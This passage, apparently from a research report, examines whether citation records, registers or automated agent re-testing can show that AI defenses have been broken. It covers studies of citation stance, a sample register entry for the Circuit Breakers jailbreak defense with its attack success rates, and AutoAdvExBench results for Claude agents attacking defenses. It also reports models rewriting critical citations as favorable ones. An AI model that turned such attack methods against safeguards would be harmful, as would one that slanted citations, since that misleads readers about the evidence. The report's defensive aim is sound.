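The librarians explain that they counted a citation as "supporting" only if the retracted study had passed the review's selection and appraisal and become part of its data, not whenever the review cited it uncritically. They apologize for describing their rules too briefly. They also wrongly say that most of the citations in their study were "mentioning", when the figure was 39 of 98.

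Scite's staff are right about the main point, though their examples are poor. A review that adds a trial's data to its own results relies on the trial but doesn't test it, so by scite's rule "mentioning" is a defensible label for many of the 40 citations the librarians called supporting. Bakker and colleagues respond that reviews do evaluate claims, for example by checking studies for bias or recalculating a result with one study left out. That argument seems stronger for the 17 contrasting citations, some of which may report such evidence. Neither side relabeled the 98 citations under scite's rule, so we can't tell from the study how often scite is wrong by its own standard.

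The absence of contrasting labels isn't very suspicious either. Scite labels 92.6% of all citation statements as mentioning, 6.5% as supporting and 0.8% as contrasting, according to its developers. At that rate, 98 typical citations would include no contrasting ones about 45% of the time.

The shareholdings matter little to the argument about definitions, which anyone can check by comparing the two sets of rules, but more to the advice to rely on the company's own accuracy figures.

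The librarians showed that readers can't learn from scite's labels whether later authors trusted or doubted a paper, which many readers would want to know. Their finding about missing citations also holds, because it doesn't depend on any definition, and the company's reply doesn't address it. If a classifier had a recall of 0.80 on the citations it could read, but could read only 98 of every 313, the tool would find about a quarter of the contrasting citations.

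The two meanings of a dispute can produce very different counts, as the vaccine paper shows. According to a George Washington University blog, in March 2021 scite counted 2 of more than 1,000 citation statements about the paper as confirming and 7 as disputing (its name for contrasting at the time). A separate 2019 analysis by Suelzer and colleagues found that 838 of 1,153 works citing the paper did so negatively. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because one work can contain several statements. Still, someone who saw only scite's totals could easily miss that this is among the most discredited papers in medicine.

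False alarms are also a serious problem when a label is as rare as scite's "contrasting". Suppose 8 of 1,000 citations are contrasting, and a classifier finds 6 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 992, or about 20. Only 6 of its 26 flags are then correct, a precision of 23%, even though it classified about 98% of the citations correctly.

### Can language models do better?

Scite is a recent product of research, under way since at least 2006, on classifying why papers cite each other. Early work used hand-written rules and lists of telltale features. Kunnath, Pride and colleagues (2021), in *A Meta-analysis of Semantic Classification of Citations*, name research evaluation as a key use of this classification, because many people doubt that counting citations judges research fairly. A shortage of labeled examples has partly limited progress. Jiang and Chen, in *Contextualised Segment-Wise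 Citation Function Classification*, attribute the small datasets to the difficulty of labeling citations, and note that the rarer categories are most affected.

Most recent tests use two collections of hand-labeled citation sentences. ACL-ARC has about 2,000, sorted into background, motivation, uses, extends, compares or contrasts, and future work. SciCite has about 11,000, sorted into background, method and comparison of results. Neither has a category for disputes. A sentence that confirms an earlier result and one that contradicts it both count as comparisons, so a high score doesn't show that a model can recognize a dispute.

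The two main ways to use a language model for this task are prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting means describing the categories to the model, perhaps with a few examples. Fine-tuning means training it further on labeled sentences. Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?*, prompted twelve openly available models and then fine-tuned the best one. Bezerra and Amancio (2026), in *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, prompted eight and compared them with fine-tuned versions of SciBERT and SPECTER, which are older, smaller models designed for scientific text.

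The table shows the F-measure averaged over the categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. All the figures, including those from the 2025 study, come from Bezerra and Amancio.

| Study | Method | ACL-ARC | SciCite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koloveas and colleagues | Best prompted model | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Koloveas and colleagues | Same model, fine-tuned | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Bezerra and Amancio | Best prompted model | 0.62 | 0.76 |
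| Bezerra and Amancio | Fine-tuned older models | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Fine-tuning performed best in both studies and on both collections. The ACL-ARC comparison in the 2026 study used only 92 sentences, so the SciCite result, from 1,466 sentences, is more reliable.

Bezerra and Amancio also varied what the prompted models could see. All eight did worse without the citing sentence, even when they had the abstracts of both papers. With only the lists of authors, they scored between 0.09 and 0.35. Accuracy in that condition didn't depend on how often other papers had cited the work, so there was no sign that the models were relying on memory of famous papers. Adding abstracts and authors to the citing sentence sometimes helped, but it lowered the scores on SciCite when the prompt included three examples.

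Defining each category in the prompt raised the SciCite score by 0.095 for one model and 0.028 for another, the only two tested this way. Models that reason at length before answering were no more accurate than the others and took 22 to 653 times as long per request.

Bezerra and Amancio review other recent work that is no more encouraging. Vodíčka and colleagues (2026) gave small models between one sentence and a whole paragraph of surrounding text. Without examples or further training, the models' average F-measures ranged from 0.01 to 0.48, while a fine-tuned model reached 0.73. Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that leading language models often gave conflicting readings of the same citations, and blamed this partly on companies changing their models without publishing version numbers.

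The two studies in the table used models with at most 27 billion parameters, which are small by late-2026 standards. The best current models may well do better. But some of the difficulty comes from the categories. A single citation can have several purposes, so a collection that allows only one label per sentence will count some reasonable answers as wrong.

### A looser definition

Liu and colleagues used a more recent model, Gemini 3 Flash, to label citations by stance. Their sample was 1,746 papers from three 2025 natural language processing conferences. The model was given the citing sentence, the text around it, the section heading and the title of the citing paper, but not the title of the cited one. It labeled 21% of the human-written citations as supporting, 19% as contrasting and 60% as mentioning.

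Three people independently labeled 90 of the sentences, and the judge matched the majority on 73% of them. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The sample contained about equal numbers of each label, so chance agreement was about a third, and kappa was (0.73 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or 0.60. A second judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, managed only 0.39. For comparison, scite's agreement with the librarians works out at 0.03, though they were using different definitions. (The paper's section on limitations states that nobody validated the labels against human judgment, which its own appendix contradicts.)

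For contrasting citations, the first judge had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.80, apparently finding 20 of the 25 contrasting sentences in the sample. Its recall is probably lower across all the papers, because the sample had 30 sentences with each of the judge's labels, while the judge labeled far more of the full set as mentioning. The same error rate in the full set would give a recall of about 0.56 if the judge labeled all five missed sentences as mentioning, or about 0.78 if it labeled them all as supporting.

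The 19% is more than twenty times scite's average of 0.8%. The subject accounts for some of the difference, but much of it probably comes from how "contrasting" is defined. Liu and colleagues adapted their labels from scite's, but they count a cited work as contrasting if it is a contradictory finding, a competing approach or a baseline that the new paper improves on. In one of their examples, a paper on compressing text describes a group of rival methods as more efficient, then points out a limitation in the next sentence. The judge labeled this citation as contrasting, with high confidence. By this definition, an older defense would count as contrasting if a new paper reported better results, even if nobody had broken the older defense.

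### When a model writes the citation

Liu and colleagues mainly studied how citations change when language models write them. They removed each citing sentence and asked six models to replace it with a new sentence and real references. The share of contrasting citations fell from 19% to between 10.7% and 17.2%, depending on the model.

When the original sentence was contrasting, the replacement was also contrasting only 35% to 51% of the time, and supporting 12.5% to 31% of the time. Changes from supporting to contrasting were much rarer, at 3.6% to 7.6%. In one case, the human authors cited evidence that language models fail to use in practice what they infer about other people's thoughts. GPT-5.1 cited a different paper and wrote that language models can show such abilities.

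The judge might have rated machine-written text as more favorable, so the three human labelers also read GPT-5.1's replacements. They saw the same shift. By majority vote, contrasting citations fell from 26% to 18% and supporting ones rose from 37% to 55%, though this comparison covered only 77 sentences. Giving GPT-5.1 web search barely changed the overall result, which suggests that the shift doesn't come mainly from missing information about recent criticism.

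The task was artificial because the models had to guess what belonged in the gap. Researchers who have just broken a defense would tell the model so when asking for help with the text. The results are more relevant to background sections, where an author might let a model choose which papers to cite and how to describe them. If that becomes common, papers would contain fewer disputes for even a perfect classifier to find.

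## Does the citation record show that a defense has been broken?

Usually not. A broken defense can have a citation record much like that of a defense that held. A break turns up as a contrasting citation only if six things happen:

1. Someone re-tests the defense. Untested defenses can collect approving citations just as sound ones do.
2. The testers publish what they found. Many successful attacks probably stay unpublished.
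3. They cite the paper that proposed the defense. A commercial filter may not have one.
4. They state the result close to the citation, and not only in a table.
5. A citation index obtains the text and matches the citation to the right paper.
6. A reader or a classifier recognizes that the passage reports a break.

If each of these six things happened 80% of the time, independently of the others, the citation record would reveal 0.8^6, or about 26%, of the defenses that can be broken. The true share is probably much lower, because far fewer than 80% of defenses get re-tested.

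### Results far from their citations

A stance tool that reads only the sentences around a citation misses results given elsewhere in the citing paper. A paper that tests many defenses may report its results only in a table that lists the defenses by name, without citations.

Bulk citations cause a similar problem. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports in one sentence that Tramèr and colleagues got past thirteen recent defenses. The next sentence lists the defenses by reference number without repeating that they failed, so a classifier would need to see both sentences to work out what happened to them. Just before this, the survey mentions that two other studies broke "multiple defenses", but it cites only those studies and not the defenses they broke.

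Searching for a defense by name doesn't solve this. The paper by Tramèr and colleagues names none of the thirteen defenses in its title or abstract, so a search of titles and abstracts would miss the most important thing written about some of them.

Later papers also keep using broken defenses as baselines. In June 2026, the PATCHER paper compared its method with TAR, which Qi and colleagues had already broken. These comparisons are reasonable because a new defense should beat the old ones, but each adds a citation to the old defense, and the citing paper may not mention that it was broken.

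Authors can also change a preprint's title, as Zloczower and colleagues did, so a reader who follows a citation of an early version may find a different title and a milder conclusion.

### An audit that flagged the wrong references

Extracting and matching citations can go badly wrong, as İlter found in an audit of 50 survey papers on language models (*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, 2026). In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the papers' citations couldn't be traced to any existing work, and took this as evidence of widespread AI-generated errors. After a reader asked how the figure fitted with the paper's breakdown of the failures, İlter rechecked everything and withdrew the estimate in November.

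The first audit extracted citations from PDF files. This often removed the space after a reference's identifier, so the software looked up the identifier with the next few words attached, found nothing and recorded the reference as invented. It also counted pieces of tables and captions as references. It extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, and the stored per-paper figures list those papers with a rate of zero.

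For the second audit, İlter took the reference lists from the papers' source files and reviewed the 326 references that software couldn't settle. Of the 9,012 references that could be checked, 13 (0.14%) appeared to be fabricated. None of the 13 was among the 939 citations flagged in the first audit, so that audit was wrong about which references were fake as well as how many. Nine of the 13 were in papers it had failed to process.

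The new estimate is much better supported, though no second person checked İlter's verdicts, which an AI assistant helped prepare. Four other references remain unresolved, and if all were fabricated, the rate would be 0.19%.

Changed titles were a minor problem. Only four references cited a renamed preprint with an identifier that pointed elsewhere. But İlter compared each citation with the titles of the preprint's first and latest versions, and a tool that checked only one of them would probably miss more.

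A tool for finding broken defenses would need the same extraction and matching. If it treated an unreadable paper as containing no criticism, any defense broken in that paper would look safe. The second audit avoids this mistake by recording "not found" and "not checked" separately. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports a similar gap, discovered only after work had started. An attempt to count citations of retracted papers in a large collection of scientific text failed because the collection had dropped nearly all the reference lists. Of the 3,001 papers checked, only three still had a reference list.

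### Sixty-five hits, sixteen breaks

Even if the classifier saw every citation, most of those it flagged could be false positives, because breaks are rare. Suppose a defense has 1,000 citations and 20 of them report a break. A classifier with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would find 16 of the 20 and wrongly flag 49 of the other 980.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
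| Reports a break | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Doesn't report a break | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only about a quarter of the 65 passages the classifier flagged actually report a break. The classifier is still useful to someone willing to read all 65, since that takes far less time than reading 1,000. The reader needs only one clear report of a break to know which paper to look at.

The number of hits is misleading if nobody reads them. For defenses with no reported break, the same classifier would return about 50 false hits at 1,000 citations and 65 at 1,300. Ranking defenses by hits would therefore largely rank them by how often they are cited. Shortly after a defense with 1,000 citations is broken, perhaps only one citation reports the break. The classifier would still return about 50 false hits, and there would be a one-in-five chance that it missed the real report.

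Even a classifier that made none of these errors would not separate breaks from other contrasting citations. Under the broad definition of "contrasting" that Liu and colleagues used, 19% of human-written citations were contrasting. Suppose the same share applies to this defense, so that 190 of its 1,000 citations are contrasting, including all 20 that report a break. Then only about one in ten contrasting citations reports a break. The other 170 might include many papers whose new method scored a few points higher than the defense.

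### How often do scientists cite a paper to criticize it?

The 2% in the example is invented, but it is close to what researchers have found in immunology. Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl (2015), in *The incidence and role of negative citations in science*, studied 762,355 citations in 15,731 articles from the *Journal of Immunology*. Immunologists labeled 15,000 citations by hand. They counted a citation as negative if it reported a failure to replicate earlier work, or a disagreement or inconsistency with it. Software trained on these labels then classified the rest.

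Software labeled 18,304 citations in an immunology journal as negative, or 2.4%. A small manual check of mathematics papers in another journal gave a similar rate, 1.7% of 2,860. The immunology figure depends heavily on the software's accuracy. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of the non-negative citations, those mistakes would make up about two-fifths of the 18,304.

About 7.1% of the cited papers received at least one negative citation. The share of papers that attract criticism is probably higher, because this figure includes only citations from one journal.

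The criticized papers had more citations than papers that nobody criticized, and most were neither obscure nor weak. Catalini and colleagues suggest that people find more to criticize in work they pay more attention to. If the same is true of defenses, a negative citation is partly a sign that a defense is well known, and a lack of negative citations might only mean that few people were interested in it.

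Criticism also had little visible effect on later citations. When Catalini and colleagues compared criticized papers with papers of the same age and similar earlier citation counts, they found only a small decline, which began eight or more years after the first negative citation. The loss had seemed much larger when criticized papers were compared with all other papers. The researchers suggest that criticism may help to refine a finding without discrediting it, or that it may go unnoticed. A reader would have to go through all the later papers that cite the original to find the criticism.

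### After a failed replication

Nobody appears to have tracked citations of AI defenses before and after they were broken. The closest comparison is with psychology and economics, where researchers have repeated hundreds of published studies and then examined how the originals were cited afterward.

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) followed 80 papers from three large replication projects. Papers that failed to replicate had received 153 more citations on average than those that succeeded, or about 16 more per year. This gap did not change significantly after the replication results came out. Among later citations of 34 of the failed studies, only 12% acknowledged the failure.

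A blog post with almost the same title as the study, *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), collects several criticisms. The press release misreported 153 more citations as "153 times more". Carol Ting objects to classifying papers as replicable or nonreplicable by whether the second study reached statistical significance, since one inconclusive study doesn't make the original false. This choice affects the main result, because when Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used the size of the replicated effect instead, its relationship with citations was only marginally significant.

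One commenter on the blog worries that replicators may choose famous and surprising papers, which could create a link between fame and failure to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy tried to avoid this by using only replication projects with objective selection rules. None of these criticisms weakens the 12% figure much, although some authors may have left out a failed replication because they reasonably thought it inconclusive.

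*Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) found even less acknowledgment. It followed 98 psychology papers published in 2008 and re-tested in a replication project that reported its results in 2015. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the originals also cited the replication. A failed replication reduced citations of the original by 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

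Results in economics are similar. Coupé and Reed (2022), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, began with 204 replicated studies, just over half of which the replicators judged refuted. They compared each study with others that had nearly the same yearly citations before the replication appeared, and found no evidence that a negative result reduced a study's citations. Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, looked at critical comments published in the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal. Other papers barely cited the comments, and citations of the originals didn't fall even when a comment identified a serious problem. When surveyed, the critics and the original authors often disagreed about whether the original contribution still stood. Developers and attackers of AI defenses could easily have the same disagreement over a threat model.

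Stronger contradictions don't seem to change citations much. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke and colleagues, 2021) examined four prominent cases in which many laboratories had together contradicted an earlier finding. Favorable citations fell slightly and unfavorable ones rose slightly, but most authors who cited the originals ignored the contradiction, according to the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP.

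In a guest post for The Good Science Project, von Hippel writes that studies have fairly consistently found that failed replications don't correct the record. The largest psychology study, *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023), found some correction. It compared the citations of 228 papers that had failed to replicate with each paper's trend before the failure. It estimated a 14% decline, from about 24 citations a year to 21, and the decline grew over time.

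The studies disagree less than they seem to, because the smaller ones could have missed a 14% decline. But Clark and colleagues did not compare these papers with ones that replicated successfully, so the decline could have had a cause other than failed replications. For example, psychologists could have been losing interest in older research of this kind because standards had become stricter.

Either way, the effect is too small to identify a discredited paper. A single paper's citations in a given year commonly differed by a third or more from the prediction of Clark and colleagues' model, so a loss of three citations would look like ordinary variation. They also point out that large replication projects tend to draw attention to the overall result rather than to the particular papers that failed. The same could easily happen when one attack paper breaks a dozen defenses.

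### After a retraction

Retraction is science's clearest warning about a paper, because the journal itself withdraws it. Coupé and Reed cite two studies of biomedical papers, which estimated that retraction cut yearly citations by 65% and 69% compared with similar papers. Memon, West and O'Connor (2025) report in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* that famous papers lose the most citations and that their retractions attract more attention.

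But authors who cite a retracted paper rarely mention the retraction. A 2021 study by Hsiao and Schneider, described in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026), found that only 5.4% of passages citing retracted papers in a large biomedical archive mentioned the retraction. Researchers who know about a retraction apparently tend to stop citing the paper, so a stance classifier has no text in which to detect their disapproval. The remaining citations come largely from people who don't know about the retraction or don't mention it.

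Retracted papers also continue to be cited. In a random sample for *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, 212 of 397 retracted papers had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. A check of how the later papers used the retracted ones failed its own quality test because publishers' websites blocked the automated reader too often. Of the 24 citations it could confirm, none mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results, but these are too few to establish a rate.

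A person could instead ask a language model whether a paper is still considered sound. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of public attention. Without access to the web, the models identified only 12% to 18% of the retractions. They falsely reported a retraction in at most about 0.1% of their answers. Even when they correctly identified a retraction, their explanations were often wrong.

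Thelwall also used the models to look for clear errors in the methods of thousands of ordinary published articles. The models flagged such errors in most articles from every journal tested, and one model flagged them in nearly all. A manual check of some of these flags found a mixture of wrong, trivial and plausible claims. Flags this common don't help identify the bad papers. The models are modest by late-2026 standards, and a model that can search the web might do far better, but it could find a break only if someone had published it in a form the model could read.

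Few papers are retracted, so failed replications are probably a better guide to what happens after a defense breaks. If citing authors mention a formal retraction only about one time in twenty, they probably don't mention an attack reported in someone else's preprint much more often.

### Reading abstracts for signs of change

One alternative to citations is to look at what researchers write about a method. *Citations Are Late* (Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko, 2026) tested this on the shift from recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time, to Transformers, the design behind today's language models. The study used a cheap language model to classify the abstracts of papers from 2013 to 2022 by whether they assumed that recurrent networks were the right tool, disputed this or reported their limitations.

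They compared these signals with CD₅, a citation index that measures whether later papers cite a new work instead of the work it builds on. It uses citations from the five years after a paper appears. The share of abstracts that assumed recurrent networks crossed the alarm threshold in early 2016. The Transformer paper came out in the second quarter of 2017, so its CD₅ score wasn't available until the second quarter of 2022, 25 quarters after the alarm.

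Twenty of those 25 quarters come from the five-year wait that CD₅ requires. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the other five as harder to achieve. In a second test, on the adoption of deep networks for images, the earliest signal came one quarter after the breakthrough, so the entire lead came from CD₅'s wait.

Even the five quarters are less impressive than they sound. The alarm goes off when a signal rises well above its earlier level, and it went off in this case because the share of abstracts that relied on recurrent networks had risen from about 20% to about 61%. Recurrent networks were then at their most popular, and only later data could show that they would decline. The signal for papers disputing recurrent networks, which is much closer to a report of a break, never reached its threshold in that test.

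CD₅ and two related citation indexes stayed close to zero throughout the change, so waiting five years wouldn't have helped much. The indexes couldn't score the Transformer paper at all because its records in OpenAlex, a large open citation database, were fragmented. People who labeled about 100 abstracts by hand agreed well on whether a paper relied on recurrent networks, with a kappa of about 0.83 when both labelers considered the question relevant. But Ustyuzhanin and colleagues tested only two changes, both chosen because they were already well known.

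A change of this kind is also very different from a break. Recurrent networks still worked after 2017, but researchers had found something better, and thousands of abstracts reflected the change. A break concerns one claim, and the evidence may be a single row in one paper's table. The typical quarter in the study had about 250 relevant papers, enough to measure a trend, whereas a defense may have only one published re-test. Reading text avoids the wait for citations, since a paper that reports a break contains the result on the day it appears. But software would have to read the whole paper, including its tables, and compare the attack with the threat model in the original defense paper.

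## Would a register or automated re-testing work better?

Either would probably work better than reading citations, and they would work best together. A register is a public list that links each defense to every later test of it, so readers don't have to search through hundreds of citing papers. But a register can only record tests that someone has run, and one early register soon ran short of tests to record. Automated re-testing could supply more tests, although the AI agents with published scores failed to break most of the real defenses they attacked.

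### RobustML

The RobustML website lists defenses against adversarial examples. Anyone can submit a defense or an independent analysis of one, as long as the code is public. A table gives each defense's paper, dataset, threat model, accuracy on ordinary images and claimed robustness, with a final column for later analyses. For defensive distillation, the claim is a 0.45% attack success rate on MNIST when the attacker may change up to 112 pixels. A companion package, robustml, lets authors specify a threat model in code and other people run attacks under it.

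Even recording a defense's original claim can be difficult. The site lists PixelDefend as claiming 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, while Athalye and colleagues gave the claim as 46%. For random resizing and padding, the site lists 86% and Athalye and colleagues gave 32.8%. Papers usually report several results for different attacks, so the numbers may come from different tests. The 86% also counts only images that the classifier got right before the attack. Someone who starts from the higher figure will think the later attack reduced accuracy by more.

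The list has 17 rows from 14 papers, the newest from a 2019 conference. By 2021, there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, though many don't propose defenses. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) explains that RobustML relied entirely on tests submitted by other researchers, which "do not occur often enough".

### RobustBench

The RobustBench team dealt with this shortage by running a standard test themselves. They take a model trained by a defense's authors and run four existing attacks on it in sequence, without tuning them to the defense. Almost all the models were less accurate under this test than their original papers had reported. In 2021, their leaderboard had more than 120 results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. If another attack lowers a model's accuracy further than the standard ones, a separate column shows the lowest accuracy anyone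 has found.

The software also warns when a result looks unreliable, because a standard test can miss weaknesses. One model kept 18.5% accuracy under the standard attacks, but the attack without access to the model's internals did much better than those with access, which is a warning sign of hidden gradients. When Croce and colleagues reran that attack from more starting points, accuracy fell to 7.4%.

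RobustBench accepts only defenses that have usable gradients, give the same answer every time and don't run an optimization process while classifying. These conditions closely match the three ways of hiding a gradient, so thermometer encoding and random resizing, both broken in 2018, wouldn't qualify. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the leaderboard, but they think reliable results matter more than including every defense. The leaderboard is therefore a poor guide to which defenses have failed, because it leaves out many of those most likely to fail, and a defense's absence from it doesn't show whether the defense works.

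RobustBench recorded progress, within its limits. The best entry in 2024 kept 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, according to a copy of the benchmark's documentation in ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*. Mądry and colleagues had claimed 46% in 2017 with the same limit on changes to the image.

The project now seems dormant. The open-source software tracker ecosyste.ms dates the last code change to March 31, 2025. In February 2026, SourcePulse's *robustbench by RobustBench* listed the last change as 11 months old and rated the maintainers' responsiveness as "inactive", though it also described the project as actively maintained.

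Keeping a plain list of papers up to date is much easier. Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025. A research group has continued it with a program that finds and adds new papers every week, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. But the list doesn't record which defenses have held up to later scrutiny.

For language models, a register could build on Every Eval Ever, a shared database of evaluation results from papers and testing software. Batzner, Nelaturu and Stachura (2026) report that it covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks in a single format. Since the database holds evaluations of every kind, a defense register would also have to link each result to the defense's original claim and threat model.

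### Which score should later papers repeat?

In their 2019 guide to testing defenses, Carlini and colleagues say later papers should report a defense's score under the strongest published attack instead of its original score. A paper that compares a new method with thermometer encoding on CIFAR-10 would list thermometer encoding's accuracy as 30% instead of 80%. They also advise authors in their checklist to find out whether anyone has broken a defense before using it as a comparison, which authors could quickly look up in a register.

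The rule can mislead if authors apply it to only one of the defenses being compared. Suppose a paper reports a 5% attack success rate for a new jailbreak defense on a static test, and lists Circuit Breakers at 100%, the rate under adaptive attack. The new defense looks twenty times better, but nobody has attacked it nearly as hard. A fair comparison would put the same effort into attacking both.

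### A sample entry

Circuit Breakers has enough later tests to show what an entry for a language-model defense might look like.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Defense | Circuit Breakers (Zou and colleagues, June 2024) |
| Claim | Average attack success rate of 3.8%, down from 38.1%, including attacks not used in training |
| Threat model | One message per conversation. Some attackers can also manipulate the model's internals |
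| Model version | Llama 3 8B, with separate results for Mistral 7B |
| Code | Public, with the trained models |
| Test, July 2024 | Schwinn and Geisler, with access to the model's internals: 51.7%, or 100% with 20 answers per request |
| Test, August 2024 | Li and colleagues, people holding long conversations: 51.7%. Outside the threat model |
| Test, October 2024 | *AmpleGCG-Plus*, automated: about 2%, on a version the testers trained themselves |
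| Test, October 2025 | Nasr and colleagues, adaptive: 100% |
| Authors' reply | Helped with the July 2024 test, having already called that attacker unrealistically strong. Replies to other tests: not checked |
| Status | Broken for single messages since October 2025. No claim about long conversations |

The entry lists the tests in order and marks the one that falls outside the original claim. The label "Not checked" keeps readers from assuming that the authors didn't respond when the register only lacks that information.

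An entry should also give the date someone last looked for new tests. Otherwise, readers can't tell an abandoned register from one with nothing new to report.

### Who would settle disputes?

The defense's authors and its attackers both have a stake in the status, so neither should decide it. Two reviewers who worked on neither paper could decide it instead, with a third to break ties. They would run the attack if its code is public, check a sample of the claimed successes by hand, and decide whether the attack stayed within the threat model. The entry would still list an attack that fell outside the threat model, but that attack wouldn't change the status.

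The authors would see the result before publication and could add a reply. If the reviewers couldn't agree, the status would be "disputed", with both sides' figures. That is less informative than "broken" or "held", but better than leaving readers to discover the disagreement themselves.

Many disputes would be easier to settle if the claim about what a defense does were already on record. For example, it was only after the dispute over jailbreaks that Anthropic published its detailed list of what Claude Fable 5's classifiers are meant to stop. A register could require such a list before accepting an entry.

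Neutral reviewers may be hard to find. A small group has carried out many of the best-known attacks, and some of its members also design defenses. For example, five of the people who broke the twelve language-model defenses helped create CaMeL, so they shouldn't review CaMeL or its close competitors.

### Can software fill in the register?

Somebody also has to find the later tests and copy out their results, and language models could do some of this. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five AI tools could find 102 articles that mention a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. The best tool found 42, then 82 when the researchers repeated the search with a university library login. Access should be less of a problem for AI defenses because so many of the papers are free to read.

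Judging which articles mattered was harder. Of the 102 articles given to three tools, 18 discussed the weather pattern in substance and 84 only mentioned it in passing. All three tools identified the 18, but they also misclassified 40% to 79% of the passing mentions as substantial, so only about a fifth to a third of the articles they picked out mattered. This error is tolerable in a register, since a person can discard false alarms when checking the flagged papers. Missed papers would be worse, because nobody would know to check them.

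Finding the important result inside a paper may be a bigger problem. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) gave four language models 24 biomedical papers and a long questionnaire about each. On many of the questions, two of the models agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. But people had found 13 places where a paper contradicted itself, and when the models read the whole papers, two of them caught just one and the others caught none.

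The models did much better when the researchers gave them only the relevant passages, tables or figures. GPT-5 found 12 of the 13 contradictions, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 11 and GPT-5 Nano found 9. The fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, returned no results because of technical limits. The paper attributes the earlier failures to limits on how much text a model can take in. That explanation seems incomplete, because the researchers had chosen models that could hold a whole paper and the questionnaire, and because isolating a passage also shows the model where to look.

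These were contradictions within one paper, but a broken defense involves a conflict between two papers. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the result suggests a way to build a register. Software would find every passage and table row that names a defense, then ask a narrow question about each one, such as what the attack success rate was. A person would confirm the answer before the defense's status changed.

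### From 10,000 papers to 46

Even a perfectly kept register would contain no results for defenses that nobody has re-tested, and that is probably most of them. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents could do the re-testing. It again concerns image classifiers, partly because success is easy to measure there. A program can count the altered images that the classifier gets wrong, so no judge has to decide whether an answer is harmful.

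Carlini and colleagues narrowed about 10,000 papers that might concern adversarial examples down to 211 varied defenses with public code. Most of the 211 didn't run after a few hours' work, usually because they needed outdated software or lacked proper instructions. The researchers stress that this doesn't make the papers wrong. They got the code from 46 papers (22%) to work, which gave them 51 versions to attack because some papers had more than one defense or implementation.

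Carlini and colleagues added 24 defenses from a teaching course, which had rewritten real defenses as short, clear programs. For each defense, an agent received the code and 1,000 images to alter within a fixed limit. The attack succeeded if it brought the classifier's accuracy below half its normal level. The last two rows of the table come from the version they published at a conference in July 2025.

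| Attacker | Simplified code | Real code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

(The first version is inconsistent about Claude 3.5 Sonnet on real code. Its text gives 6 successes out of 51, and the caption to a chart gives 9.)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did about equally well on simplified code, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defenses. A test using only simplified code would have missed most of that improvement.

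Many of the failures had little to do with security. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 real defenses. In 20 of the 40 failures, it never got the defense's code into a form it could attack. None of the models in the first version broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old edition of TensorFlow, a machine-learning toolkit, because they kept calling functions that didn't exist in that edition.

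The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense. Even at the higher price, attacking 60 defenses would cost about $225, compared with at least 150 hours of an expert's time. Someone could afford to repeat the tests whenever a better model came out, and a defense that survived several generations of attackers would deserve more trust.

Today's models are much better than Opus 4 at long programming tasks, so agents could probably now score well above 37%. But nobody appears to have published newer scores on this benchmark.

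### Were people wrong to say this couldn't be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues ruled out automating adaptive attacks in 2020 because no single strategy suited every defense. RobustBench's maintainers argue that a fixed set of attacks can still measure robustness fairly accurately, but only if their register excludes the defenses that most need an adaptive attack.

An agent can read the code, try an attack, look at what went wrong and try something else, which is roughly what Tramèr and colleagues did by hand. The 2025 scores show that agents can automate some of this work, even if no fixed recipe can. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was weakest where Tramèr and colleagues thought people were needed. When its attack followed a misleading gradient, it never worked out how to fix this. In one case, part of the defense had no gradient, so it made one up using the sum of the pixels, which was useless for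 finding an attack.

The success rates also don't measure the share of defenses whose claims are false. The benchmark compares accuracy under attack with normal accuracy, not with the paper's claim. The claimed accuracy of cascade adversarial training under attack was only 16%, and that claim held. An agent that confirmed the 16% would almost certainly get credit for a successful attack, because 16% is far below half the normal accuracy of any useful classifier. A re-testing service would have to compare each result with the claim in the register.

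### What automated tests would miss

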